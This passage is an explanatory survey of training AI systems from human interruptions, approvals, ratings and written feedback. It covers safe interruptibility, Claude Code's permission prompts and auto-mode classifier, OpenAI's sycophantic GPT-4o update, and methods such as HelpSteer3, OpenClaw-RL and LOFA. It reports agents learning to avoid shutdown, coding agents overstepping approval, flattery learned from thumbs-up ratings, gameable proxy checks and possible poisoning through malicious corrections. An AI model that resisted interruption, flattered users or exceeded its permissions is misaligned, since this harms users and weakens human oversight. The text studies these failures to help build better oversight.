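Sarsa's estimate is more accurate, because half the trips do fail. But the designers want the robot to behave as if nobody will interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent "safely interruptible" if it learns to do this, and they prove that Q-learning has this property and Sarsa doesn't. A small change to Sarsa's update fixes this by replacing the forced action with one the robot's own policy would have chosen.

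Q-learning loses this protection if the designer treats the shutdown as a grade. Suppose the robot loses 1 point whenever going outside is followed by a shutdown, as it would under RLIF's rule. The value of going outside on rainy days is then −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, which lowers the average to 0.4, so the Q-learner stays inside too. It also stays inside if the program records the shutdown as a result of trying to carry the box, because carrying then seems to work only half the time.

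The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, so the stop button must sometimes fail early in training and becomes fully reliable only in the limit. Those early failures would be unacceptable when the aim is to prevent catastrophes, as it was for Saunders and colleagues. The result for Q-learning also assumes a finite set of situations, with a separate estimate for every action in each. HIL-SERL's update, like Q-learning's, assumes that the robot's own policy will choose the next action, but HIL-SERL uses neural networks, so the proof doesn't cover it.

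More importantly, Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is already correct. If the warehouse robot were safely interruptible and its reward ignored flowers, it would go back to driving over a flower bed after every stop. The person would have to stop it forever or find another way to tell it what was wrong. In RLIF, the timing of stops alone was enough to teach a robot a difficult task in 20 minutes, so a robot designed not to learn from stops may learn much more slowly.

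A separate grade avoids much of this loss. The person first stops the robot and then indicates whether it did something wrong, so a shutdown for rain needn't count against it. HIL-SERL shows that robots can learn quickly when the grade comes from a source other than takeovers, though its tasks differ too much from RLIF's to show which method is faster. Grading separately seems most worthwhile when the machine could interfere with its own supervision. When the only way to avoid a takeover is to do the task properly, learning directly from takeovers is a reasonable shortcut.

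### Approving and interrupting coding agents

Coding agents are language models that edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, where they may be able to change their own permissions. For a long time, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Users could veto each step, or turn the prompts off and interrupt when something went wrong.

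Experienced users give agents automatic approval more often, but they also interrupt them more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and that the share was over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5 percent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) among new users to about 9 percent among experienced ones. Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from checking each step to watching and intervening, although they may also give the agent harder tasks that need more input.

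People who are asked to approve every step don't seem to examine the requests closely, so this arrangement may be less safe than it sounds. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. Users do reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, perhaps because plans raise more questions of preference than routine commands do.

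Anthropic tested attention more directly by paying 1,053 people to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of participants refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The participants weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may be more careful in real work. Still, the drop suggests that frequent requests reduce the attention a veto depends on.

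The company's alternative, called auto mode, uses a classifier to approve or block actions, much as the Blocker replaced the human overseer in Atari. It stopped 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. This evidence comes from Anthropic about its own product, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

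The Blocker learned from one group of vetoes, whereas the auto mode classifier is a language model that applies written rules and reads the user's messages to judge what they have authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" some work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the work's history. An approval can be as ambiguous as a veto, because it may cover one command or every similar command from then on.

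When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. The Atari agents' penalties came with no such advice. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Human interruptions are harder to interpret. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 of them by cause, and these were the most common:

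| Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| They had changed what they wanted | 5% |

The last three reasons account for 19 percent of interruptions and don't imply that the agent did anything wrong. Even a person who interrupts to add missing context may be making up for an incomplete request. Under RLIF's rule, the agent would lose a point for giving someone enough help to finish the job.

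## Ratings, replies and edits from chatbot users and annotators

A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer can mean that the answer was right, that it was pleasant to read, or that the user wanted to say thanks. Users who want to say more usually do so in their next message, where they may judge the last answer, correct it and ask for something new. Companies can collect ratings, comments and rewritten answers separately by paying annotators to provide them, but this takes far more work.

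### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Three days later, the company began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains these models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and user approval. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers such ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings probably added to the flattery, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

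An example with invented numbers shows how a new signal can do this. Someone asks a model whether to quit their job and sell candles. The model can either point out problems with the plan or call it brilliant.

| Answer | Main signal | Ratings signal | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out problems | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Calls the plan brilliant | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

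Training favours the honest answer under the first weighting and the flattering answer under the second, even though each answer's scores on the two signals don't change.

The update also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data. Each change, including the use of ratings, had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the flattery once they were combined. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company gave no results for versions that left out one change at a time, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

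Before the release, OpenAI also tested the new version with a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. These users seemed to like it. But a model that has learned to earn thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them, so this was a poor check for flattery, and OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response over their doubts, a decision it later called wrong.

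People also rate an answer long before they know how good the advice was. The candle seller can press thumbs-up on "brilliant" today and go out of business in a year. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also planned to let people choose between several default personalities, which would let someone who likes a warm tone ask for it without rewarding warm answers for everyone else.

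Some of the thumbs ratings may have expressed thanks or encouragement, like some of the praise in Sophie's Kitchen. But the same result could have occurred if everyone had used the button only to show how much they liked an answer. The mistake would then be assuming that an answer users liked was also good for them, and adding a second button for advice would not correct that assumption.

### What people write after a bad answer

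A reply can be much more specific than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether that extra detail helps a model fix its answer. They used a language model to find feedback in real conversations and sort it into five categories.

| Category | Example | What the message may contain |
|---|---|---|
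| Repeat or rephrase | "Actually, I wanted..." | The original request again |
| Make aware with correction | "No, I said Tuesday, not Thursday" | A judgment and a correction |
| Make aware without correction | "That is incorrect" | A judgment |
| Ask for clarification | "Are you sure?" | A doubt, or a sincere question |
| Positive feedback | "Great, thanks" | A judgment, or politeness |

The researchers left out positive feedback, since they were interested in repairs. They also left out feedback that expressed a personal preference. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has not found a fault that matters to everyone who wants pasta. A second language model classified only 47.9 percent of the feedback as applicable to other users asking the same question. A person who checked 165 of these decisions agreed with 86 percent of them.

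For 1,000 of the remaining cases, a model revised the original answer twice, once with the user's feedback and once with only the conversation up to that answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged whether each revision had dealt with the user's complaint. Gemini 3 Flash, the larger of the two revising models, succeeded in 70 percent of cases without feedback and 89 percent with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B rose from 26 to 53 percent.

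The larger model could fix most problems by trying again, but feedback helped with many of the rest. The test favours the revisions written with feedback, because the judge assessed whether each revision did what the user wanted, and only these were written with that information. The judge was also unreliable on real conversations. Its agreement with a human check had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

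The researchers therefore ran a second test in which they knew what was wrong with each answer. They took 500 difficult requests with good answers and had a model plant an error in each answer in four ways, for instance by swapping cause and effect or deleting an essential detail. The model also wrote the feedback a user might give. The judge's kappa was 0.81 in this test. Feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86 to 96 percent, and the smaller model's from less than half to about 80 percent.

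This test also compared corrections with bare judgments. For some of the planted errors, the simulated user gave less information.

| What the simulated user wrote | Gain for the larger model | Gain for the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| How to fix the problem | 9 points | 32 points |
| What the problem was | 6 points | 17 points |
| Only that the answer was wrong | 3 points | 10 points |

Saying only "wrong" helped about a third as much as giving a correction. It helped partly because every answer contained an error, so the feedback was always true. Real users sometimes reject correct answers, and a model that changes its answer whenever a user rejects it has become agreeable in another way.

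Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge which of the two revisions was better, without showing it the feedback, and it often failed to pick the improved one. In the 215 real cases where the larger model solved the problem only with feedback, the judge preferred the successful revision 34 percent of the time. For the smaller model, it did so in 54 percent of 274 such cases. The models made more changes to style, such as tone and layout, when they had no feedback, and the judge seemed to favor those changes.

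Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the first judgment, given the kappa of 0.24. But the judge also made many mistakes on the planted errors. For the larger model, it preferred the corrected answer in only 55 percent of those cases. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think this explains why Liu, Zhang and Choi, who used a reward model to compare the answers, concluded in 2025 that user feedback was too noisy to be much help. A developer who lets such a judge choose the training data could discard corrections that users supplied.

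### Why people give so little feedback

Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people, 11 of them experienced with chatbots, about what stops them from giving useful feedback. They analysed the answers using the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation, such as staying relevant and giving the right amount of information, and identified four barriers:

- **Common ground:** The chatbot loses track of the goal, so the person gives up or starts a new conversation, which also discards the context. Ten of the 16 had trouble with lost context.
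- **Verifiability:** The chatbot makes things up, and checking takes so long that people skip it. They can't report errors they haven't noticed.
- **Communication:** People know something is wrong but can't put it into words, and the chatbot doesn't ask.
- **Informativeness:** The chatbot does too much or too little, and people reply with something like "try again" instead of explaining.

Most of the inexperienced users didn't know they could give feedback. Others found it quicker to accept a mediocre answer and fix it themselves. That may be sensible for the user, but the chatbot's developers learn nothing from it.

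The researchers then built FeedbackGPT, a ChatGPT-like interface with extra tools for giving feedback. Users could highlight a passage in green if it was good or red if it needed work, and attach a comment. A "huddle" panel showed questions to help them turn a vague complaint into a specific request, and another tool suggested improvements to their feedback before they sent it. They could also undo a step, compare two answers side by side, reuse common instructions and ask how the model had interpreted their feedback.

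Twenty people used both FeedbackGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, in random order, for at least 20 minutes each. They wrote texts based on their own experience, such as a fellowship application, so the model needed information that only they had. The researchers then assessed each feedback message.

| Average per person | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback messages that referred to the goal | 32% | 58% |
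| Feedback messages that said what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Feedback messages that were clearly worded | 78% | 85% |
| Characters per feedback message | 242 | 585 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in clarity. People still wrote things like "Need one more version". The increase in length may be partly artificial, because the program added the highlighted passages to people's messages.

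The highlights come closest to separate channels. Users can mark one passage as good with a green highlight and use a comment to say what to do with another. One participant said marking the good parts gave them confidence that the model would leave them alone. A thumbs-down on the whole text could not have given them that confidence. The program still sent everything to the model as text, but it labelled each highlight as "good" or "needs improvement".

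Better feedback did not clearly lead to better results. Participants rated their finished texts 3.91 out of 5 with FeedbackGPT and 3.87 with ChatGPT, and their productivity was almost the same. Nobody else graded the texts. Nine of the 20 participants felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them. Because everyone got all the tools at once, the study can't show which tool helped most.

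### Comments as training material

Researchers can ask paid annotators for more feedback than chatbot users will volunteer. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) used about 5,000 Reddit posts. For each post, an annotator chose the better of two summaries, described the most important fault in a third, and wrote an ideal summary.

A model can't learn directly from a comment such as "this leaves out why she moved", because the comment is not itself a summary. The researchers therefore turned comments into examples to copy:

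1. A language model writes a summary, and a person comments on it.
2. The model writes five revisions based on the comment.
3. The model estimates how well each revision follows the comment, and the program keeps the best.
4. The researchers train a model to produce that revision from the post alone, without seeing the first summary or the comment.

The comparisons were used differently, to train a reward model that could then pick the most promising of 64 summaries. Other people judged the results against summaries written by annotators.

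| Method | How often people preferred it to a human-written summary |
|---|---|
| The model that wrote the first summaries | 22.5% |
| A model trained on those first summaries | 27.3% |
| A model trained on human-written summaries | 28.9% |
| A model trained on revisions based on comments | 31.3% |
| The same, with the reward model picking the best of 64 | 50.8% |

The model learned to write better summaries from comments, and comparisons helped choose among them. Using both worked better than using either alone. But the table doesn't show that comments are a better channel than comparisons, because picking the best of 64 summaries from the original model, which needed only comparisons, also beat every method in the first four rows. That method takes much more computation for each summary requested, so the two channels differ in how much computation they require in use as well as in what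 the model learns from them.

Training on the revisions had only a small lead over training on human-written summaries, compared with the margins of error of about 1.7 points for each method. The lead was still surprising because the human-written summaries were better than the revisions. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that the model learned to imitate the revisions better. After training on 1,000 revisions, it predicted new ones more accurately than a model trained on human-written summaries predicted new human-written summaries.

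The revisions also often failed to address the most important criticism in the comment. The chosen revision addressed it 57 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent when the model revised without seeing the comment. The earlier report got good results from only 100 comments, but in 2023 the method did worse than the original model when it used 100 comments. The researchers wrote the 2022 comments themselves and often described what the new summary should contain. Hired annotators wrote the 2023 comments, which were more varied and so may have been harder to use.

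### HelpSteer3

NVIDIA collected the same three kinds of message on a larger scale and for many more tasks, including programming, science questions and conversations in 13 languages. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes the written feedback and the edits, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes the preferences.

| Message | What the annotator did | Amount in the released data |
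|---|---|---|
| Preference | Chose the better of two answers on a scale from "slightly" to "much" better, and gave a short reason | 40,476 pairs |
| Written feedback | Wrote 50 to 250 words about one answer | 81,642 answers |
| Edit | Rewrote an answer to follow other people's feedback | 14,461 answers |

Three to five people stated a preference between each pair of answers and commented on both, and the researchers kept the three who agreed most. Agreement among the remaining preferences was very high (weighted kappa of 0.89), partly because the researchers had dropped the outliers and the pairs on which people disagreed strongly.

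One group of people wrote feedback on the answers and another group edited them. This kept the explanation separate from the correction, but editors had to follow advice they might disagree with. At first, many editors ignored the feedback and made the changes they thought were needed. These edits tended to make answers shorter, probably because deleting text is easier than writing it. NVIDIA had such edits redone and kept the rejected versions as examples of bad edits.

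The researchers used the data to train two models based on Llama 3.3 70B. The feedback model writes comments like the annotators', and the edit model uses comments to revise an answer. At first the edit model returned about 30 percent of answers unchanged, perhaps because human edits also keep most of the original text. To stop this, the researchers trained a reward model to prefer good edits over both unchanged answers and edits that didn't reflect the feedback. They then used reinforcement learning to train the edit model to score well with this reward model.

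No person takes part when the system is running. An ordinary chatbot writes a draft, the feedback model writes ten comments on it, and the edit model rewrites the draft using up to three of them. The table shows how one chatbot, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, scored on Arena Hard, an automatically graded set of difficult requests.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | 85.0 |
| Chatbot comments on its own draft and edits it | 84.6 |
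| Feedback model comments, chatbot edits | 85.4 |
| Feedback model comments, edit model edits | 87.0 |
| Best of 16 drafts, without comments or edits | 88.5 |
| Eight drafts with more comments, then the best edit | 91.0 |

Most of the small differences among the top scores are within the margin of error of about 1.5 points. The gain from eight drafts is clearer because that system used about as much computation as picking the best of 16. A weaker chatbot, the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, gained much more from a single round of comments and editing, rising from 62.4 to 74.8.

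An edit model that saw no comments scored 84.5, while an equivalent model that saw them scored 86.4. But on an easier benchmark, the model without comments did better. Wang and colleagues conclude that feedback matters mainly for difficult requests.

In a small test, human annotators compared the full system's answers with the chatbot's own on 44 requests. They preferred the system's answer 16 times and the chatbot's 7 times, and had no clear preference 21 times. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 about 9 percent of the time.

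These results don't establish that comments and edits need separate models, because the chatbot that did both jobs had no special training for either, and nobody trained a single model to do both. The data does show that it helps to separate judgment from advice within a comment. Every comment had to open with a verdict such as "The response is mostly helpful", and many of the feedback model's comments then only described what was good, which the edit model couldn't use. When the researchers generated more comments and favoured ones containing words such as "however" and "lack", the score rose from 87.0 to 89.0.

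### Splitting a verdict into its reasons

Written feedback can also make judgments clearer. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, point out that a bare "good" or "bad" reflects an unknown mix of reasons. For example, the most popular comment is the funniest in some online forums but tends to be the most correct on a mathematics forum.

Their method uses a language model to break each HelpSteer3 comment into yes-or-no judgments, such as "accuracy of information: yes" and "code readability: no". The model has to cite the words that support each judgment. The researchers kept a judgment only if the other annotators had raised a similar point, which cut the total from about 1.2 million to 100,000. Three volunteers checked 126 of the judgments, and the majority agreed with 89 percent of them.

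The resulting reward model takes an answer and a named quality, and predicts whether the answer has that quality. Models of this kind reached 86.2 percent on RM-Bench and 81.4 percent on JudgeBench, two tests of how well a model picks the better answer. The best standard reward models trained on the HelpSteer3 preferences reached 82.4 and 73.7 percent. Wang and colleagues also found that the new models did better than standard ones when both learned from matching data.

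Users can ask the model to score a single quality, such as accuracy, so that a wrong answer need not score higher for being charming. A thumbs-up on a flattering answer does not indicate to a reward model which quality the user was rating.

### The cost of asking for more

Detailed feedback takes longer to give. Scheurer and colleagues found that their annotators took an average of 61.5 seconds to compare summaries, 182.5 seconds to write a comment and 195.5 seconds to write an ideal summary. Commenting was therefore only slightly faster than writing the summary, at least for summaries of a few dozen words.

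At that pace, 5,000 comments take about 253 hours, enough time for the same people to make nearly 15,000 comparisons. The experiment used the same number of each, so the comments took about three times as much human effort. More comparisons might well have helped, since the reward model's accuracy was still rising, from 67 percent with 1,000 comparisons to 73 percent with 5,000.

Asking people for more work also yields fewer usable items. HelpSteer3 has edits for only about 18 percent of the answers that have feedback. This is partly deliberate, because the researchers didn't request edits for answers that most annotators had called perfect, which need no correction, or useless, which need a complete rewrite. An edit channel therefore covers mainly the answers in between.

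Annotators fill in every field because it is their job. NVIDIA could require its annotators to give a reason of 10 to 50 words with each preference, but a chatbot that required users to explain every thumbs-down would probably get fewer ratings. If the comment box is optional, many users will leave it empty. Those who fill it in may be unusually angry, patient or skilled at explaining, so developers can't assume that the others would have said the same.

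Replies in conversation partly avoid this problem, because people write them to get a better answer for themselves. They take no extra time for the user, but someone has to find the feedback in them and work out whether it applies to anyone else. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used replies only to revise individual answers, whereas OpenClaw-RL trains a model on both the judgment and the advice in a reply.

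## OpenClaw-RL and the split between score and hint

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant for the total in an expenses file, gets a made-up figure and replies, "you should have checked the file first". That reply contains both an evaluation and a correction. OpenClaw-RL trains personal assistants while people use them. Users can reply however they like, and the system turns each reply into a score and, where possible, a written hint. Wang, Chen and colleagues found in *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) that a model shared by three simulated users learned their preferences fastest when it was trained on both scores and hints.

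### From one reply to two signals

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that works with files on the user's computer. In OpenClaw-RL, the language model behind it runs on a server that receives every exchange, and the user's next message serves as evidence about the previous answer. A second language model, the judge, processes that message in the background, so the user never has to wait:

1. The judge reads the answer and the reply. It votes +1 if the answer did what the user wanted, −1 if it didn't and 0 if the reply leaves this unclear. It can vote several times, in which case the majority becomes the score.
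2. The judge decides whether the reply contains a correction that could have improved the answer. "You should have checked the file first" does, but "thanks, looks good" doesn't.
3. If there is a correction, the judge writes a hint of one to three sentences, such as "Open the expenses file and read the total before answering."
4. The system adds the hint to the original request and gives both to the assistant's own model, which now acts as a teacher.

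The teacher goes through the old answer token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) instead of writing a new one. At each position, it calculates how likely each possible next token would have been with the hint. Training then moves the probabilities the model gives without the hint towards the teacher's. The aim is for the assistant to check the file next time without a reminder.

For example, the answer might have begun with "The", as in "The total is", or with "Let", as in "Let me open the file". Suppose the model gives these words probabilities of 75 and 25 percent without the hint, and 20 and 80 percent with it. The system subtracts the logarithm of the old probability from the logarithm of the new one, which gives −1.32 for "The" and +1.16 for "Let". It then clips both numbers to the range from −1 to 1 and multiplies them by the old probabilities, which gives −0.75 and +0.25.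 Training therefore makes "The" less likely and "Let" more likely. The real system does this for the model's four most likely tokens at each position.

The score is much cruder. A vote of −1 pushes down every token in the answer equally, including a polite greeting that nobody minded. The system adds the two signals together in its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = *w*₁ × (loss from the score) + *w*₂ × (loss from the hint)

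Both weights are 1. When a reply contains no correction, the hint part is 0 and the model learns only from the score. When the judge votes 0 but still finds a correction, the model learns only from the hint.

The learner therefore receives two channels from the person's one, but the score still mixes criticism with new requests. The judge is told to treat any request for a change as negative feedback, never as a neutral new instruction. If the assistant reports the correct total and the user then asks to see it in euros, the correct answer probably gets −1, though the hint would at least preserve the request.

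### Choosing a hint and limiting its effect

The judge writes up to three candidate hints for each reply. For each hint, the system compares the model's four most likely tokens with and without the hint at every position in the answer, and counts how many appear in both lists. It uses the hint with the highest total. For example, if three of the four tokens are in both lists at every position of a 100-token answer, the hint scores 300.

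Wang and colleagues choose hints this way because training becomes unstable when the teacher favours tokens that the model would almost never produce. The clip serves a similar purpose by limiting how strongly any one token can affect an update. When they trained a tool-using model without the clip, its answers kept getting longer until half of them reached the length limit, compared with a fifth when they used the clip.

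The choice of hint made a clear difference. In a test with a larger model, the simulated users needed an average of 12.5 sessions with selected hints, 16.1 with randomly chosen hints, and 15.8 with scores alone, so adding random hints brought no benefit.

However, overlap measures how well a hint fits what the model already tends to write, not what the user meant. "Be more careful" might hardly change the model's probabilities and so be selected over "read the file first". The faster learning suggests that the selected hints were generally useful, but Wang and colleagues did not check them against the users' intentions.

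### How many sessions it took

The three simulated users were a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, all played by a language model. They used OpenClaw to solve, grade and comment on school maths problems, one problem per session. The opening message of each session did not mention the user's preferences. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions it took before the assistant's first response met those preferences three times in a row.

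| Average sessions needed | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Mem0 is a memory system. It stores notes about the user and adds them to later requests, without changing the model.

Learning from hints alone was slowest mainly because there were fewer hints than scores. Every clear reaction gives a score, but only some replies contain a usable correction. The system updates the model after every 16 samples, so if a third of replies contained corrections, 48 replies would allow three updates from scores but only one from hints. A model that learns only from hints also receives no training signal when it does the right thing and the user thanks it.

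When hints arrive, they help by showing what the model could have written instead. In one variant, the hint could only raise or lower the probability of tokens already in the answer, which reduced it to a judgment of each token. The average in that variant rose from 10.3 sessions to 31.0.

The shared model may have learned faster partly because three users fill a batch of 16 samples sooner than one does. That can't be the whole explanation, since learning from hints alone was no faster with a shared model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the three users' preferences were related, so that learning one helped with the others.

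For a single user, training on both signals was no faster on average than keeping notes. The student's preferences took 19.2 sessions to learn with OpenClaw-RL and 13.4 with Mem0, which keeps notes. The model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and OpenClaw-RL does save space by not adding notes to every request. But Wang and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may absorb private information, and that misleading or malicious corrections could poison it.

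### What counted as satisfying the user

The session counts measure learning speed. They reveal little about fidelity, because the researchers checked each preference by a simple feature of the text.

| User | What the user wanted | What the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Homework that doesn't look AI-written | Bold text, numbered lists and heavy formatting such as boxed answers |
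| Teaching assistant | Specific and detailed grading | Whether the text had at least 100 tokens |
| Teacher | Friendly and patient comments | Warm phrases such as "well done!" |

A long grading report that finds mistakes in a perfect solution would pass the teaching assistant's check. An impatient comment from the teacher could pass if it included "excellent!" The assistant may have learned the broader preferences too, but these checks can't distinguish that from learning the feature alone.

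The student's case is even less clear. The paper describes a student who wants to hide the use of AI, but the prompt in its appendix describes one who wants to understand the homework, and it forbids the student from asking the assistant to hide its help. This second student complains when an explanation is too polished or skips steps, and an answer with no bold text could still skip steps.

A better test would give the user a preference with no obvious marker, such as wanting comments to address the most important mistake. People could then compare the assistant's comments from before and after training without knowing which were which.

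### Does a score help once there is text?

In OpenClaw-RL, adding scores to hints cut the number of sessions by about two thirds. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) got a different result on programming problems in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. Their method, SDPO, uses the same kind of teacher, but the text the teacher is given comes mostly from running the model's code. For example, if a program crashes, the teacher is given the error message and the line where it happened.

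This can locate a mistake precisely. In one example, the model writes a function that lists the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback is "Don't include n." When the model rereads its code with this remark, it lowers the probability of the part that extends the list to *n* and leaves most of the rest unchanged.

The researchers compared SDPO with an improved version of GRPO, a common method that learns only from scores. GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each score with the average. If every attempt fails, all the scores equal the average and the model learns nothing, but with SDPO it can still learn from the error messages.

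On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8 percent accuracy and GRPO 41.2 percent. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts.

The gain could have come from the content of the feedback or from having a separate signal for each token. To find out, Hübotter and colleagues averaged the teacher's signals into a single number for each attempt, as coarse as an ordinary score. This version still did better than GRPO, so the content helped even without a separate signal for each token. The full version, which kept those separate signals, did better than the averaged one.

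Adding GRPO's score to SDPO helped a very small model but slightly hurt larger ones. A small model often can't identify its mistake from an error message, so it makes a poor teacher, and the score helps compensate. A stronger model seems to learn less well when the same update combines SDPO's precise signal with the cruder score.

Scores probably helped more in OpenClaw-RL because hints were scarce. A program can return an error after every failed attempt, but a dissatisfied user may just leave. SDPO also uses scores indirectly, by giving the teacher a successful attempt at the same problem if the model has produced one. In a shorter training run, accuracy was 39.9 percent with only the program's output as feedback, 42.6 percent with only a successful attempt and 48.3 percent with both.

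### Using the score to check the advice

A score can't show that a hint is wrong if both come from the same user reply. If a user mistakenly insists that the total is 500, the judge may score the correct answer −1 and write a hint to say 500 next time.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, use a separately computed score to check what the advice achieves. The model answers a question, receives a written critique and tries again. One of their two methods then trains the model to give the revised answer straight away, as Scheurer and colleagues did with summaries, but the score determines how strongly it learns from each revision:

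weight = score of the revised answer − average score of the first answers

Suppose a quarter of the model's first answers to a maths problem are right, so their average score is 0.25. If a critique leads to a correct revision, which scores 1, the weight is 0.75 and training makes that answer more likely. If the critique leads to a wrong revision, which scores 0, the weight is −0.25 and training makes that answer less likely. Bad advice can still waste time, but the model doesn't learn to follow it to a wrong answer.

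Song and colleagues compare revisions with first answers so that the model can learn from even the most useful critiques. If the critiques were so good that every revision was right, comparing the revisions with each other would give each a weight of 0, and the model would learn nothing from them.

The other method trains the model to predict the critique. The model can learn from this even when its answer was wrong, and can later criticise its own work. Both methods outperformed training on scores alone in reasoning puzzles, competition maths and creative writing. By contrast, rewarding the model across the whole conversation improved its second answers but hardly changed its first ones. It had learned to use a critique when it got one, which doesn't help someone who wants a good answer straight away.

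This safeguard works only if the score doesn't depend on the advice. That is possible for a maths problem, which has a correct answer, but when a teacher wants friendlier comments, the only standard is the teacher's reactions.

### Purchases and remarks from real shoppers

Whether the customer buys something gives an online shop a separate score for its assistant. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) used logs from Jingyan, a shopping assistant on the Chinese site JD.com. Their method, LOFA, trains a model first on purchases and then on customers' remarks.

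In the purchase stage, the model ranks the products from a search. It gets a reward of 1 if the product the customer bought comes first, 0.63 if second, 0.5 if third and 0 if it isn't in the top ten. The model gets −1 if it breaks the required format.

In the remark stage, another language model reads the customer's next message and sorts it by type. The researchers discarded messages in which the customer had only changed the subject or given up, which left 8,249 examples:

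| What the customer did | Examples |
|---|---|
| Added a requirement the assistant could have inferred | 5,413 |
| Rejected the suggestions without saying what to change | 1,987 |
| Pointed out that the assistant had ignored a stated requirement | 673 |
| Revealed a preference by comparing products | 176 |

The teacher then receives the old answer, the customer's next message, the message's type and a short explanation of what was probably wrong. As in OpenClaw-RL, the teacher is the same model with extra information.

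Zhang and colleagues tested the results on logs they had kept out of training. They measured how often the model ranked the purchased product first and how often its new answer resolved the problem raised in the customer's next message.

| Training | Purchased product ranked first | Problem resolved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 54.7% |
| Purchases only | 41.1% | 56.8% |
| Remarks only | 27.8% | 60.1% |
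| Remarks, then purchases | 42.0% | 59.2% |
| Purchases, then remarks | 42.1% | 60.2% |

Purchases mainly improved the ranking, and remarks mainly improved the answers. Training on both preserved each gain but added almost nothing to it. This is good evidence that the two signals contain different information and that a model can learn from both without losing much of either gain. It doesn't show that either signal makes the other more useful.

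The ranking results are based on real purchases, so they are stronger evidence about people than OpenClaw-RL's simulated sessions. The other measure is weaker because the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, identified the problems and judged whether the new answers resolved them, and no customer reacted to those answers.

In one published example, a customer wanted clothes that could arrive the same day. The original assistant listed sets due to arrive the next day, and the customer left without replying. The trained model recommended sets from some of the same brands and presented them as eligible for 30-minute delivery. The judge counted the problem as resolved, but the example doesn't show that the clothes could have arrived that day.

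The example also treats the customer's departure as a complete rejection. That seems likely here, but in other conversations a customer might leave for an unrelated reason, such as the doorbell ringing.

### Polite thanks after a failure

OpenClaw-RL instructs its judge to count it as a sign of success when the user says thanks or moves on to something else. Some people thank an assistant that has failed them, so the judge could reward the assistant for giving up.

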